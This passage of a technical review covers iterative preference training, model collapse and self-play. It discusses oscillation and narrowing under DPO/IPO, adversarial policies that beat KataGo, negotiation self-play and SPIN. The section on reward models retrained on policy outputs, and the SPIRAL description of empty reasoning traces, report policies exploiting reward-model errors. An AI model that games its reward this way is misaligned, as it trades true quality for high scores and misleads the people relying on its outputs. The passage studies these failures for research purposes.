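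Even in a single round, the source of the samples can change which answer training favours. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability 0.55 and answer 3 with probability 0.6, while answer 2 beats answer 3 with probability 0.95. If a fixed source produces answer 3 in 80 per cent of cases and the others in 10 per cent each, answer 2 has a win rate of 0.855 and answer 1 only 0.585. Training then favours answer 2, although answer 1 beats each of the others more often than not. On-policy sampling can correct this. Once answer 2 makes up 90 per cent of the samples, with the rest split evenly, answer 1 has the higher win rate, at 0.55 against 0.52 for answer 2.

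Chen and colleagues prove that for any given judge, some sampling distribution puts such an overall winner first, but no single distribution does so for every possible judge. DPO's solution also depends on the sampling distribution unless the judge's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and collecting more data does not remove this dependence.

Sampling good answers more often can also concentrate probability on one of them. Two good answers might beat a poor one 98 and 97 per cent of the time, so comparisons with poor answers separate them by only one percentage point. If one of the two beats the other 70 per cent of the time, comparisons between good answers separate them by 20 points, and training shifts much more probability to the better one. Chen and colleagues prove that this sharpening occurs when a few clearly separated good answers rank above a long tail of poor ones.

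### Oscillation under cyclic preferences

Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. The Nash equilibrium policy is uniform, giving each answer a third of the time. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ are also exactly uniform, the policy stays uniform. Its stability depends on whether a small deviation grows or shrinks.

Suppose answer 1 becomes slightly too common. The reference keeps a share $\alpha$ of that deviation. The comparisons do not push answer 1 back down, because it beats one rival as often as it loses to the other. They raise the answer that beats it and lower the answer that it beats. In geometric terms, this second movement is at right angles to the original deviation, and its relative size is $a\beta\lambda/\sqrt3$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the deviation grows if

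$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

With $a = 0.3$, each answer beats the next 80 per cent of the time. Oscillation then starts at $\beta\lambda$ of about 2.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and at about 5.8 when $\alpha$ is 0. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a small deviation grows by 14 per cent a round and completes a cycle in about ten rounds when $\beta\lambda = 4$, but shrinks by 4 per cent a round when $\beta\lambda = 2$.

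When $\alpha$ is 1, any positive $\beta\lambda$ makes the equilibrium unstable. This is the circling that Swamy and colleagues saw in their simulated robot. It is consistent with their theorem, which concerns the average of all rounds, and with the convergence of MPO, which does not refresh its reference every round. How fast deviations grow depends on the step. With $a = 0.3$, they grow by 1.5 per cent a round at $\beta\lambda = 1$, too slowly to matter in a run of six rounds, but they double every round at $\beta\lambda = 10$.

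DPO works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as probabilities near an even split. This makes the fraction in the condition 16 times as large as for IPO, so oscillation starts at a quarter of the $\beta\lambda$. In the example, the thresholds fall to about 0.6 and 1.4. A common DPO penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to $\beta = 10$ here, far above both thresholds when sampling is fully on-policy. However, developers usually stop training well before it reaches the exact solution, which makes the real step smaller.

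Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy and for any judge:

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde A\|_2 < 1$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the table of win probabilities with one half subtracted from every entry. Its norm $\|\tilde A\|_2$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and equals $\sqrt3\,a$ for the three-answer loop. There is a gap between the two conditions, shown for $a = 0.3$.

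| $\alpha$ | Convergence guaranteed below $\beta\lambda$ of | Oscillation proved above $\beta\lambda$ of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 0 |

Inside the gap, small deviations from the equilibrium die out, but the theorem does not rule out failure when the loop starts further away. The guarantee is conservative because it allows for the worst policy at every step and adds the two effects as if they pointed in the same direction. Its condition also gets stricter as the number of possible answers grows. With 1,000 possible answers and no other information about the judge, the guarantee requires $\beta\lambda$ below about 0.004 even with a fixed reference. For free-form text, the theorem is useful mainly for showing which changes help stabilise the loop: a more fixed reference, smaller steps and more samples from a fixed source.

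### Narrowing under consistent preferences

Consistent preferences remove the circling. Suppose the judge ranks all answers, and each answer does at least as well as the next one down against every opponent and strictly better against at least one. (A Bradley–Terry judge with no tied scores satisfies this.) For two answers A and B, with A ranked higher, the update rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \beta g_t$$

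where $g_t$ is A's win rate against the mixture $\mu_t$ minus B's.

When $\alpha$ is 1, the old log-odds carry over in full and every round adds a positive amount. Chen and colleagues show that these amounts never shrink towards zero as long as some samples come from a fixed source that can produce every answer. The odds in favour of the top answer therefore grow without limit, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, falls to zero.

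A partly fixed reference stops this growth. Each round now discards a share $1-\alpha$ of the accumulated log-odds, until the loss balances the gain. At that point, with $g$ for the difference in win rates there,

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{\beta g}{1-\alpha}$$

The policy can come very close to giving only one answer, although no answer reaches probability zero. For example, in the earlier game with answers A, B and C, A's win rate is 0.2 above B's and B's is 0.1 above C's, whatever the opponents, so $\lambda$ has no effect. With $\beta = 2$ and a uniform fixed reference, the policy ends up as follows:

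| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Entropy (maximum 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.451 | 0.302 | 0.247 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.257 | 0.172 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the policy stops where it would be after ten rounds with a fully refreshed reference. Refreshing the reference most of the way therefore leaves only a weak anchor.

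Chen and colleagues conclude that a more varied reference cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration. That is true when $\alpha$ is 1, because the starting odds become negligible beside the growing total, but it is too strong when $\alpha$ is below 1. The fixed reference's log-odds then appear in the final policy at full weight, and they matter less only because the other term becomes large as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

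The judge's preferred answer takes over. If the judge is right and users need only one good answer, this narrowing is what the developer wanted. It does harm when the judge is wrong or when variety matters, as when a model writes stories or tries several approaches to a hard problem. Even a slight bias in the judge is enough to cause narrowing. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge picks the longer one 51 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 2$ and a reference refreshed every round, a policy that starts at even odds gives the longer answer 88 per cent of the time after 100 rounds and 98 per cent after 200. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the longer answer's share levels off at 55 per cent.

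For $\alpha$ below 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the top answer's probability eventually reaches at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{e^{\beta\lambda\delta/(2(1-\alpha))} - 1}$$

where $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference in win rate between neighbouring answers against the fixed source $\pi_0$. This bound says nothing at $\lambda = 0$, where the exponent is zero, or as $\lambda$ nears 1, where $\delta$ vanishes. It can be uninformative in between too. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound is negative although A ends up with 98 per cent of the probability. The separate factor $\lambda$ in the exponent comes from a step in the proof that counts $\lambda$ twice, whereas the update rule contains it only inside $\mu_t$. So the bound is poor evidence for the paper's claim that more on-policy sampling always increases concentration.

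### Simulations with human ratings

Chen and colleagues also looked for these patterns in less artificial preferences, using HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated 35,331 model answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts and four answers to each. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. The preferences could form a loop if, for instance, one answer won on correctness, another on coherence and a third on verbosity.

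This gave 4,924 tables of win probabilities with strongly consistent preferences and 118 with loops. They left out the other 2,455, which fitted neither description. Loops appeared for under 2 per cent of prompts, even though the random choice of qualities encouraged them.

The researchers then applied the update rule for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities. In the cyclic tables, oscillations became stronger on average as $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ rose, though their strength varied greatly from table to table. In the consistent tables, entropy fell towards zero. Both patterns remained when the researchers replaced the exact win probabilities in two example tables with the results of five simulated comparisons per pair.

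The effect of on-policy sampling was less clear. When Chen and colleagues varied $\lambda$ separately, a larger value slightly raised the final entropy in the consistent tables, contrary to their general account. This may be because four answers are too few to include much of the long tail of poor answers that their one-round theorem assumes. $\alpha$ affected oscillation much less in the DPO simulations than it did with IPO.

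Each "policy" in these simulations was a list of four probabilities that the computer could set exactly, not a language model, and 3,000 rounds is several hundred times as many as developers usually run. The simulations show that tables built from human ratings can produce oscillation and narrowing under this update rule. Finding out how often either happens in a real model, with shared parameters and a handful of rounds, would take experiments.

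### A reward model that learns from the policy's answers

Many developers do not keep the judge fixed. They retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's newest answers, so that it stays accurate on the text the policy now produces. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can make matters worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains a policy against a reward model.)

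The policy now influences its own future judge, because its answers become the judge's training data. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters that the reward model reaches after training on that policy's answers. Let $J$ be the usual objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. The full gradient of this objective has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*) + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi^*), \qquad F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$$

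The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which measures how the objective changes if the policy changes and the reward model stays the same. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures the policy's indirect effect through the reward model. A change in the policy alters the training data, which changes the reward model and therefore the scores it gives. Ordinary training computes only the first term.

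Gauthier and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can result. A reward model's score is the answer's true value plus some error, and training cannot separate the two. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the policy gives more of them, and they fill the next batch of training data. Retraining the reward model may correct that error, but by then the policy has moved towards confident answers, and further training takes it into other regions where the reward model is unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting loss of true quality despite high scores *alignment collapse*. The policy may still give varied answers when this happens.

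Their proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. Restoring the exact term would not be an obvious safeguard. The objective $F$ still counts the reward model's scores and not true quality, so the exact term favours any answer that makes the next reward model more generous overall. The protective effect comes from accurate labels: if people mark down an overrated answer, retraining lowers its score. The practical version of FPO keeps only this effect of an answer on its own score. In the simplest case, where the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the corrected reward is

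$$r_\phi(x,y) - \gamma\,\big[r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big]\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The squared gradient measures how easily training on this answer would change its score. An overrated answer loses reward and an underrated one gains it.

A developer who knew $U$ would not need a reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from the two most recent reward models. If an answer's score fell after the last update, the method treats the answer as overrated.

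In simulations with a known true value, ordinary training drifted away from the best action, while the version of FPO given the true value came close to it. But either of two simpler changes also largely eliminated the collapse. One was enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, and the other was keeping all earlier training data. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. The collapse in these simulations was therefore partly due to a small reward model losing what it had learned from earlier data. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, which was false at all 81 points the researchers checked.

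The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and was trained to imitate one of them. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest reward, while FPO selected the one with the highest corrected reward. A frozen copy of the starting model stood in for human judgment. It scored each answer by the average log-probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, and the reward model's labels came from these scores.

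Gauthier and colleagues then compared the trained models on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, using Qwen3.5-9B as the judge.

| Comparison | First model won | Second model won | Ties | First model's win rate, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true scores against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
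| FPO with true scores against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2 per cent result is more striking but less useful, because that version could use the stand-in for human judgment on all eight candidates before choosing. The stand-in also favoured text that the starting model was likely to write, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to that model. This is hard to rule out without a comparison with the untrained model.

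The lookahead version is the one a developer could use. Its estimates had the right sign about 93 per cent of the time, but its advantage was small, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each model came from a single training run. The experiment is a reasonable first demonstration of the correction, but it does not establish that alignment collapse is common in language models.

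### Copying without selection

Both of these theories involve a judge that favours some answers over others, but the better-known *model collapse* can happen without one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies a chain of models, each trained to imitate the unselected output of the one before.

The basic cause of narrowing is sampling error. If an answer has probability 0.001 and the next model learns from 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it. A model that copies its data exactly will then never produce that answer, and neither will its successors. Rare answers disappear first, and if the process continues long enough with samples of a fixed size, only one answer remains. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for bell curves, where the variance eventually falls to zero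 if each generation fits a curve to a sample from the last.

Preference training narrows the policy onto the judge's favourite answer, whereas pure copying narrows it onto an answer determined by chance. Under pure copying, each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so a mistake that the first model makes 10 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of becoming the only output.

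Real language models degrade less completely over a few generations. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text generated by its predecessor. Later generations predicted the original text less well and also produced strings that the first model would almost never have written. When each generation's data included a random 10 per cent of the original text, the loss was only minor. (Those runs also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

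Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined the role of the original data more directly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test error rose steadily when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Error still rose, though more slowly, with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, so the larger quantity of data did not explain the result.

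Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation $i$ adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, because its output is a smaller share of the accumulated data. The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. The original stories in the experiment prevented collapse because they stayed the same while the models changed. Human authorship was not the reason, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

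Keeping the original data does not fully prevent degradation. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly as generated samples were added to the original data, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), a small fixed share of human data does not stop the decline, though a large enough amount can.

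*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can cause it. Much of the disagreement over collapse is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in their theory as error that grows without limit. The 0.1 per cent result concerns a model that stops improving as its dataset grows, which can happen while its error remains bounded.

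Selection and copying can also occur together. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a model that retrains only on its own samples that people have picked. The average reward rises while its variance falls to zero, much as in Chen and colleagues' model when the reference follows the policy completely. The paper also analyses mixing in samples from real data or the original model, which provides a fixed anchor.

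Sampling error can destroy variety even when the judge rates the answers equally. Under Chen and colleagues' update rule, equally good answers keep their relative odds when $\alpha$ is 1, because they have the same win rate, but this does not hold in a training run with a limited number of samples. In a controlled test in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method rewarded three correct answers equally. One happened to appear more often in the early samples, so training reinforced it more, and it became more frequent still. The share of correct answers stayed high, but the variety among them collapsed.

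Average scores can hide this kind of loss. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions with the help of a reference solution. It cites measurements on Qwen3-8B in which the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The self-distilled model also had higher per-token entropy than a model trained with reinforcement learning, yet its solutions were less varied. Entropy over four fixed answers, as in Chen and colleagues' simulations, measures variety directly, but in a full language model entropy can stay high when the same solution is worded in many ways.

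## Games, where the winner is known for certain

When self-play on text goes wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the judge or the opponent caused the problem. In games, the judge can't be the cause, because the rules determine who won. If a program trained on its own games still has a serious weakness, the cause must be the opponents and positions it faced, or the limits of its network and training time.

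### Learning from one's own games

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, built an early checkers program that learned by playing against a copy of itself. The program rated positions by a weighted sum of features. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha kept losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments could no longer improve Alpha's play.

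In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a neural network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon. After each move, training shifted the network's estimate of its winning chances towards its estimate for the next position. At the end of the game, training shifted the estimate towards the actual result. After about 1.5 million games against itself, TD-Gammon played close to the level of the best humans. The dice helped by taking the program into positions it would not have chosen.

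AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Before each move, the program uses a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search to run 1,600 simulations from the current position, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The moves that receive the most simulations are usually better than the network's first choice. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search results and its prediction of the winner towards the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search better. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same pace, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls a natural curriculum.

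In AlphaGo Zero, each new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent. The margin makes it less likely that a network is promoted by luck. A candidate of exactly equal strength would pass about 2 per cent of the time, and one with a true win rate of 52 per cent about 11 per cent of the time. But a new network can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older network that the predecessor had beaten.

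AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, dropped the test and always generated games with its latest network. It still became superhuman, so the test was not essential.

### Why some programs keep old opponents

A program that plays only against its latest version practises only against what that version does. If both sides abandon an opening attack, the program stops practising its defence and may lose to that attack later. The program can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, no move has an advantage, so training doesn't push the program around this cycle. The convergence theorems for plain self-play apply to the average of all rounds, and training against a pool of past versions is roughly like training against that average.

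OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against older ones. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. Its main agents played 35 per cent of their games against current versions and half against past members of the league, more often those that were hard to beat. The remaining 15 per cent were against old opponents they could no longer beat and "exploiters", agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

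With many opponents, it may be unclear which agent is best even when every game has a definite winner. An agent that beats two weak opponents 95 per cent of the time and loses 55 per cent of its games to a third wins 78 per cent overall. Another that beats all three 55 per cent of the time wins far fewer games but has no losing match-up. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of league self-play in the card game Exploding Kittens, found that the agent with the most wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. It also found that agents that copied six versions of one algorithm before self-play were stronger afterwards than agents that copied six different teachers, so more variety did not always help.

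### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and trains by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

An adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters. Since a random player would lose every game against the full program, training began against early KataGo versions that did not search and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

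The first adversary trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. These wins depended on computer rules that leave hopeless stones on the board for scoring, whereas human players would normally remove them, but KataGo had trained under the same rules. Once the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

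They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training had used. This one exploited a weakness in ordinary play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

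Unpatched KataGo lost to the adversary less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. At 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games.

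The adversary was nevertheless a poor Go player. It beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. KataGo's 97.3 per cent loss rate against the adversary puts its duality gap at about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1, so KataGo is far from a Nash equilibrium policy.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

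KataGo's developer gives a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the problem: ring-shaped groups rarely occur in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns about other groups does not carry over. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a program can get too little practice on important positions deep in the game because its self-play always starts from the opening position.

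### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start 0.08 per cent of self-play games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same attack.

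In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat every version often enough to show that the weakness remained.

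| Program | New adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round defence gave partial protection. A new adversary, trained with under 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Finding new attacks to train on was the limiting step, and took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. An adversary could induce it to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevented it from recapturing. That adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

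Because of the transformer result, they named self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a single opponent with the same habits may not explore enough. That conclusion calls for caution, because networks trained without self-play were also vulnerable in another experiment. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two networks that had learned from a million human games, using 24 recorded games of the ring attack. The attack's estimated chance of success was 70 per cent against a convolutional network and 24 per cent against a mixture of convolution and transformer layers. Ring groups are presumably rare in human games as well, so the missing positions may matter more than who played the games. We also don't know from these results how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

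KataGo switched to transformers for self-play in August and September 2026. Its training site rates the new networks above all earlier ones, but warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks. The high ratings are not evidence that the ring weakness is gone, because older versions had the weakness despite excellent ratings.

### Language models in negotiation and other games

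*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tests self-play on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for the items. They exchange messages and then submit separate claims. If the claims don't fit together, both players score zero.

The researchers tested three versions of the game with different goals. Each player tried to maximise its own points in the semi-competitive version, the two players' total in the cooperative version, and its own points minus the other's in the strictly competitive version. In each round, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds and also paid volunteers to play against the models.

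| Version | Score in self-play | Score with humans | Highest possible average in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 | 15 |

These gains carried over to new partners, but they came mostly from learning to finish the game. The untrained model reached a valid agreement with itself in 6.8 per cent of games, and the trained model did so in 96.4 per cent of semi-competitive games. When semi-competitive games with humans ended in agreement, scores did not rise with further training. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but there was little sign that it had become a better negotiator. Its semi-competitive dialogues also became shorter and used fewer different words.

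Liao and colleagues found that strictly competitive training made models better at reaching agreements with themselves but not at playing GPT-4. They tested each round's model in 100 games against GPT-4 because the average self-play score in a strictly competitive game is always zero, just as a policy's win rate against itself is always one half. In preliminary tests, the models also routinely failed to reach agreements with humans.

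Competition alone does not explain this. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because the two players' claims are compatible only if the other player asks for nothing. A competent opponent can therefore always hold the model to zero, so the model can gain little except from opponents' mistakes. The training data also differed, because positive scores were so rare that the researchers added games that ended in agreement with a score of zero.

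Later experiments had more success with competition. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared training opponents and found that self-play worked best. Opponents that are too strong produce situations unlike the policy's own, and the policy learns little from weak ones. The self-play model's average win rate against four outside opponents was about 30 per cent higher than the baselines', and it won 54.76 per cent of games against GPT-4, by then an old model.

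*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. It reports gains on games outside the training set and on eight tests of reasoning, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7, and training against fixed opponents also did worse than self-play.

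That success depended on how the researchers calculated the reward. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of results for each side of each game and rewarded the model for beating it. Without this correction, the model began to produce empty reasoning traces after about 200 training steps, even though the rules still identified every winner correctly.

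### From games to open-ended text

A Go player's moves change the position the opponent faces, so an unusual adversary can lead KataGo into unfamiliar positions. In most preference training, the policy writes its answer without seeing the opponent's, so an unusual opponent affects only the comparison. The nearest equivalent of a ring group is an unusual prompt. Training against a pool of old opponents would do little about prompts missing from the training set, though it might still reduce cycles in the policy's answers. Long conversations are more like Go, because a user can lead the model step by step into situations that were absent from its training.

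AlphaGo Zero's success is also hard to repeat with text, because the search for better answers relies on a fallible judge, and no final result corrects the judge's mistakes. KataGo's loss to an adversary is certain, but an unusual answer that beats the policy's answer may be better or may exploit a fault in the judge, and the win rate is the same either way.

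## Experiments with human text as winner and an earlier version as loser

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) avoids a judge's errors by not using a judge. It needs only demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, because the demonstrated answer always counts as the winner.

### How SPIN works

Chen and colleagues start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, or imitation training, which simply raises the probability of the demonstrations. Each round of SPIN then has four steps:

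1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$ in the demonstration set.
2. The developer pairs it with the demonstration $y$, marking $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected.
3. Training on these pairs produces a new version, $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. The new version becomes the opponent and writes the losing answers for the next round.

The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

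SPIN uses the DPO loss with the previous version of the model as the reference policy. The model that generates the losing responses and the reference policy are both updated every round, so only the human demonstrations stay fixed. Rosset and colleagues also tried SPIN-style pairs in Direct Nash Optimization.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, training stops only when the model's distribution of answers equals the distribution the demonstrations came from. If the two are equal, a pair with answer A as the demonstration and B as the sample is as common as the reverse. Because the loss curve bends upwards, favouring A raises the loss on the second kind of pair by more than it lowers it on the first, so the current policy is the best one. If the distributions differ, moving towards the demonstrations lowers the loss.

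The exact solution of one round, when the model can represent it, is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations. With $\beta = 1$, the model would match the demonstrations after one round. Chen and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the exponent 10. If demonstrations favour A over B by 60 to 40 and the model is evenly split, the exact solution gives A 98 per cent. The next round would overshoot even further the other way, because each exact round multiplies the error in the log-odds by $1 - 1/\beta$, or −9. Real training takes small steps and stops far short of the exact solution. The theorem identifies where training can come to rest, but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

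It also doesn't explain why SPIN would beat imitation training, which has the same optimum. The usual intuition is that SPIN also makes the model's own mistakes less likely. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how people in Southampton commute. The demonstration opens with an admission of having no current data, whereas the starting model invents exact percentages. After one round of SPIN, the model opens with a similar admission and gives no percentages.

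At the start of a SPIN round, the updates that lower the probability of the model's own samples cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. The average first step therefore has the same direction as in imitation training. The methods diverge later in the round, as SPIN gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well.

### The 2024 experiment

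Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat. They ran four rounds of training on 50,000 prompts from those dialogues. From the second round on, they used the previous round's samples as well as the new ones.

The leaderboard average below covers six benchmarks on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and TruthfulQA. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation, scored out of ten.

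| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
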